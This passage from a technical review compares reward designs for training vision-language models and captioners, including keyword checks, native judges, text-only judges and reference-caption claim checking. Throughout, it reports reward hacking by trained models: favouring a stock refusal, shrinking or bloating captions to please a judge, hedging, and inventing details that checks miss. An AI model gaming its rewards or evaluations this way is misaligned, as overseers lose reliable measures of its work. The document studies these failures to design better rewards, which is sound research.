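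Adding the keyword check increased hacking at every model size. The differences were only 7 to 11 answers each, but the gap was wider when the researchers added borderline questions to both training and testing. The 2B model's hacking rate was then 36.7% with the keyword check and 30.6% without it. A model can satisfy the check by naming things in the image without using them to answer the question. It can also lose points for a correct detail that isn't on the list, such as the cumin label.

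Yao and colleagues also examined just the answers that the reward scored higher than the model's earlier answer to the same question. They call the share of these marked as hacking the newly rewarded failure rate, though it doesn't check whether the earlier answer was also a failure. In several settings, this rate was higher than the share of hacking among all answers, so the reward was favouring bad answers.

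The training method also affected how often models hacked the reward. In a stress test, the researchers gave the highest reward to one stock refusal, whatever the question. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48–53% across three model sizes, while a related method, RLOO, produced 67–68%. With a third method, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 45.5% for the 8B model.

For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword program with a native judge, which looked at the image and rated each answer as grounded, partially grounded or not grounded. Adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a visual check helps only if it is reliable. That is plausible, but they tested the keyword program on safety questions and the native judge on charts, so the task may explain part of the difference. The native judge and the evaluator were also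 the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B. If the trained model learned to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts, the evaluator might accept them as well.

The study is good evidence that a bad check against stored text can be worse than no check. It doesn't test a language model judge that reads a proper description. Such a judge should be much harder to satisfy by just naming objects.

### Rewarding a caption for the questions it answers

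In *CapRL++*, Yang and colleagues train a captioner (a model that describes images) with a reward that comes partly from a text-only model. The training has four steps.

1. Strong vision-language models write multiple-choice questions about each image, with answers.
2. Another vision-language model tries the questions. The researchers keep only those it gets right with the image and wrong without it.
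3. The captioner writes several captions for the image.
4. A text-only model answers the questions from each caption, with the options in a new order each time.

The main part of the reward is the share of correct answers:

R(c) = (1/N) × Σ 1[ M(c, qₖ) = aₖ ]

Here c is the caption, M is the text-only model, qₖ is a question and aₖ is its known answer. The term in brackets is 1 if M's answer matches aₖ and 0 otherwise. The researchers use N = 8 attempts, which can repeat the same question, so a caption that leads to six correct answers earns 0.75.

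Yang and colleagues compared this with using a native judge's assessment of the caption as the reward, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-3B each time. The table gives the percent accuracy of a small language model answering the 11 benchmarks from the captions.

| Reward | Average | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.9 | 65.6 |
| Native judge, UnifiedReward 3B | 38.4 | 54.9 |
| Native judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 | 71.4 |
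| Questions answered from the caption | 48.3 | 80.5 |

The two native judges failed in opposite ways. UnifiedReward rewarded short captions, probably because its training data included many short captions from image-generation datasets. The captions shrank until the captioner wrote little more than the word "description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B rewarded long captions, so the captioner learned to write long passages only loosely connected to the image. This reward still raised the average by 2.6 points, but it was much less effective than the questions.

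These judges were small, and the questions came with an answer key that the native judges didn't have. The test also closely resembled the question-based reward, since both measure how well a text-only model answers questions from the captions. In a similar comparison on video, with newer 4-billion-parameter models, the average rose from 41.2% to 44.7% with a native judge and to 47.5% with the questions, a smaller advantage for the questions than on images.

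The question-based reward tends to favor longer captions because they are more likely to contain the answers, so the researchers added a length term. This term stays at its full value up to 2,048 tokens (very roughly 1,500 English words), then falls steadily to zero at 3,072. Without it, more than 30% of the captions in training exceeded the maximum length.

The reward also doesn't penalize an invented detail unless it leads the text-only model to a wrong answer. This probably helps explain why the captioner's coverage improved much more than its factuality in the earlier results. On one test of how well video captions cover objects, recall rose from 29.9% to 54.8%, but precision fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. The researchers say some of the extra details were correct but missing from the reference captions, so the fall in precision overstates the number of false claims.

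*CapRL++* scores descriptions against known answers. This could help developers train a better describer for describe-then-judge, but it doesn't show that a text-only judge given a description can reliably score new answers to open questions.

### Checking answers against stored visual facts

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, come closer to that use, because their text-only judge checks the trained model's answers. They wanted to fix a problem with rewarding only the final answer, which is that a model can earn the reward even when it misreads the image. After they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with only that reward, it got 38 of 50 test problems right, but it had misread the diagram in 15 of those 38.

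The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the training problems and kept 1,442 solutions that reached the correct answer. A language model then extracted short visual facts from each solution, such as the length of a line marked in the diagram. In a manual check of 100 problems, the researchers found mistakes in the facts for only four.

During training, the text-only judge Qwen2.5-32B reads the trained model's answer and decides whether it correctly states each stored fact. The perception reward is:

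perception reward = stored facts found in the answer ÷ all stored facts

An answer that correctly states three of four facts gets a perception reward of 0.75. The full reward also covers the final answer and the format. It penalizes repetition too, because the perception reward alone made the model repeat itself more.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the text-only judge with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. This native judge received the image and the answer and scored how well they matched on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives unweighted averages over eight benchmarks, in percent.

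| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 |
| Final answer and format | 50.6 |
| Final answer, format and repetition penalty | 51.7 |
| Full reward with the 32B native judge | 51.0 |
| Full reward with the 32B text-only judge | 53.0 |
| Full reward, with 20% of the text-only judge's decisions flipped | 51.5 |

The native judge's reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 100 training steps. From then on, the model trained with this judge got fewer final answers right in training than the model trained with the text-only judge, which is a strong sign of reward hacking. If the native version kept the repetition penalty, adding this judge was 0.7 points worse than having no perception reward, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

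The text-only judge did better, but it had a list of facts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and only had to make a yes-or-no decision about each one. The native judge had to work out which details mattered, read them from the diagram and combine them into one score. Although the two judges are the same size and from the same family, the comparison is between scoring against a checklist and giving an overall score. A native judge with the same checklist might have done just as well.

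Using a text-only judge didn't by itself prevent reward hacking. With a 7-billion-parameter text-only judge and the same stored facts, the reward again rose quickly and levelled off early. The trained model scored slightly lower than the original on two mathematics benchmarks, MathVerse and MathVision.

When the researchers reversed a fifth of the stronger text-only judge's decisions at random, the average fell by only 1.5 points. Random mistakes don't consistently favour any kind of answer, so they mostly slow learning down. Some judges may fail where others don't because their mistakes always favour the same kind of answer, which may do more damage than random mistakes even if there are fewer of them.

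Perception seemed to improve. Of the 50 problems that people checked, the original model read the diagram correctly in 22, the model trained on final answers in 24, and the model trained on the full reward in 30. But the perception reward only checks whether the stored facts are present, so it doesn't directly penalize additional false claims. In geometry, a false claim will often lose reward anyway by leading to a wrong final answer, but a request to describe a kitchen shelf has no single final answer, so this indirect penalty is missing.

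### Giving the judge the image and a reference caption

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tests what happens when a native judge also receives a reference caption. For its main comparison, the developers started from the same fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter captioner each time, used the same 10,000 images and training recipe, and had Gemini 3 Pro act as the judge. They compared three ways of scoring:

- The judge sees the image and gives the caption one score from 0 to 10.
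- The judge also sees a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro, but still gives one score.
- The judge lists the differences between the two captions and checks each one against the image. It then notes which caption is wrong and how serious the error is.

In the last method, a minor error counts as 1, a medium one as 1.25 and a major one as 1.6. The developers turn the results into a reward in two ways. The actor-only reward counts only the trained captioner's errors (E), while the relative reward also takes the reference caption's errors (F) into account:

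actor-only = 1 − E ÷ (1.6 × D)
relative = 0.5 − 0.5 × (E − F) ÷ (1.6 × D)

D is the number of differences. Suppose there are five, and the captioner makes one major and one minor error while the reference makes one medium error. The actor-only reward is 0.68 and the relative reward is 0.42. Leaving out details is a poor way to raise the reward, because the judge can still count an omission as a medium error. If it does so when the captioner omits the detail behind the major error, the actor-only reward rises only to 0.72. If the captioner gets that detail right, the reward rises to 0.88.

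The table shows the results after training. The captioning and counting columns are scores on Capability, a public test of detailed captions, and the last column is the average score on five visual question-answering benchmarks.

| Reward | Captioning | Counting | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Image only, one score | 65.8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |
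| Image and reference, one score | 67.9 | 37.0 | 61.3 |
| Claim differences, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 60.7 |
| Claim differences, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

When trained on a single overall score, the captioner wrote shorter captions with fewer false claims but more omissions. The reference caption reduced this problem but didn't prevent it. These judges were prompted to penalize false claims more than omissions, so the captioner may simply have learned that preference.

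The developers also ran the evaluation judge, Gemini, on the same 160 captions with and without a human-written reference. It found 1.52 false claims and 0.80 missing facts per caption with the reference, and 0.97 and 0.44 without it. The instructions also differed, and some of the extra errors may not have been real, but a reference does seem to help the judge identify what to check. In BIRCH, comparing two answers helps the judge in a similar way.

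The judge that checked the differences one by one gave the best results, at least with the relative reward. It also had to write a much longer analysis than the others, so the extra reasoning may explain some of the gain. There was still a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. In a test of the relative reward, counting all errors equally led to 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts per caption. Penalizing serious errors more heavily cut false claims to 1.32 but raised missing facts to 0.92.

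The captioner also learned to hedge, using words such as "possibly" to avoid clear claims. The developers added a penalty that multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for every hedge beyond roughly one per 90 words. Removing the penalty raised hedging from 0.89 to 1.75 phrases per 100 words, even though the judge was already instructed to treat unnecessary hedging as an error.

Gemini was the judge during training and also counted the false claims and missing facts, so those counts may be too favourable. A human audit of about 300 of its labels found 87% correct. The Capability and visual-question results are a separate check, and they broadly agree with the counts.

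*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination but gives the reference caption a more limited role. The judge looks for facts that the new caption leaves out and for claims that contradict the reference. It then uses the image to decide which caption is right, so a mistake in the reference shouldn't count against a correct caption. The reward combines scores for correctness, completeness and text quality.

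The researchers model how often false claims would escape this check. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference mentions m of them at random and the new caption makes k false claims, each about a different fact. The judge catches a false claim only if it concerns something in the reference. The chance that all k escape is:

P = (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

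If an image has 20 facts and the reference mentions five of them, a single false claim goes undetected 75% of the time, and three false claims all go undetected 40% of the time. If the reference mentions ten, these figures fall to 50% and 11%. Each additional false claim raises the chance of being caught, so even a short reference trains the captioner to make fewer of them.

This depends on the reference covering facts at random, and real captions don't. If references usually describe people but rarely describe the background, the captioner can learn to invent background details without being penalized. The judge has the image, but in this design it uses the image only where the captions differ on something the reference mentions. The reward could therefore miss the same kinds of errors as a text-only judge with an incomplete description.

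Training still improved Qwen3-VL-8B on the CapMAS captioning benchmark, raising factuality from 76.3 to 81.5 and coverage from 71.3 to 74.0. The researchers then had the trained captioner write new references and used them to train the original model again. Factuality reached 86.4, above GPT-5.4's 82.0, and coverage was almost unchanged at 74.2. At least on this benchmark, the captioner didn't gain coverage by making more false claims.

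Lu and colleagues also report that their reward agreed with human preferences in only 61.1% of pairwise comparisons. That would be a poor result on most benchmarks in this field, but training on the reward still produced a much better captioner. Pair accuracy can therefore understate a reward's usefulness as well as overstate it.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

The studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of the reward.

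| Comparison | Starting model and data | Judge strength | Evidence about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, with and without keywords | Same | Programs only | One reward adds a stored list |
| Yao and colleagues, keywords and native judge | Different tasks | Different | List or image |
| Yang and colleagues, questions and native judges | Same starting model | Not matched | Known answers or image |
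| Xiao and colleagues, text-only and native judge | Same | Both 32B | Stored facts or image |
| *ClaimDiff-RL*, three ways of scoring | Same | Same model | Image, with or without a reference |

The main *VCap* results compare the trained captioner with other companies' models, which had different starting points and training, so they provide little evidence about whether its reward is better than another. Lu and colleagues report that removing either the image or the reference caption caused the kinds of failure their analysis predicts.

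*ClaimDiff-RL* provides the fairest comparison, and its results favour giving a native judge a reference caption and having it check individual claims. It has no text-only judge, but its developers could add one by giving Gemini 3 Pro the two captions without the image and changing nothing else. Xiao and colleagues could run the matching test by giving their native judge the stored facts as well as the diagram. Without such experiments, the success of text-only rewards is better evidence for using reliable facts and narrow questions than for hiding the image from the judge.
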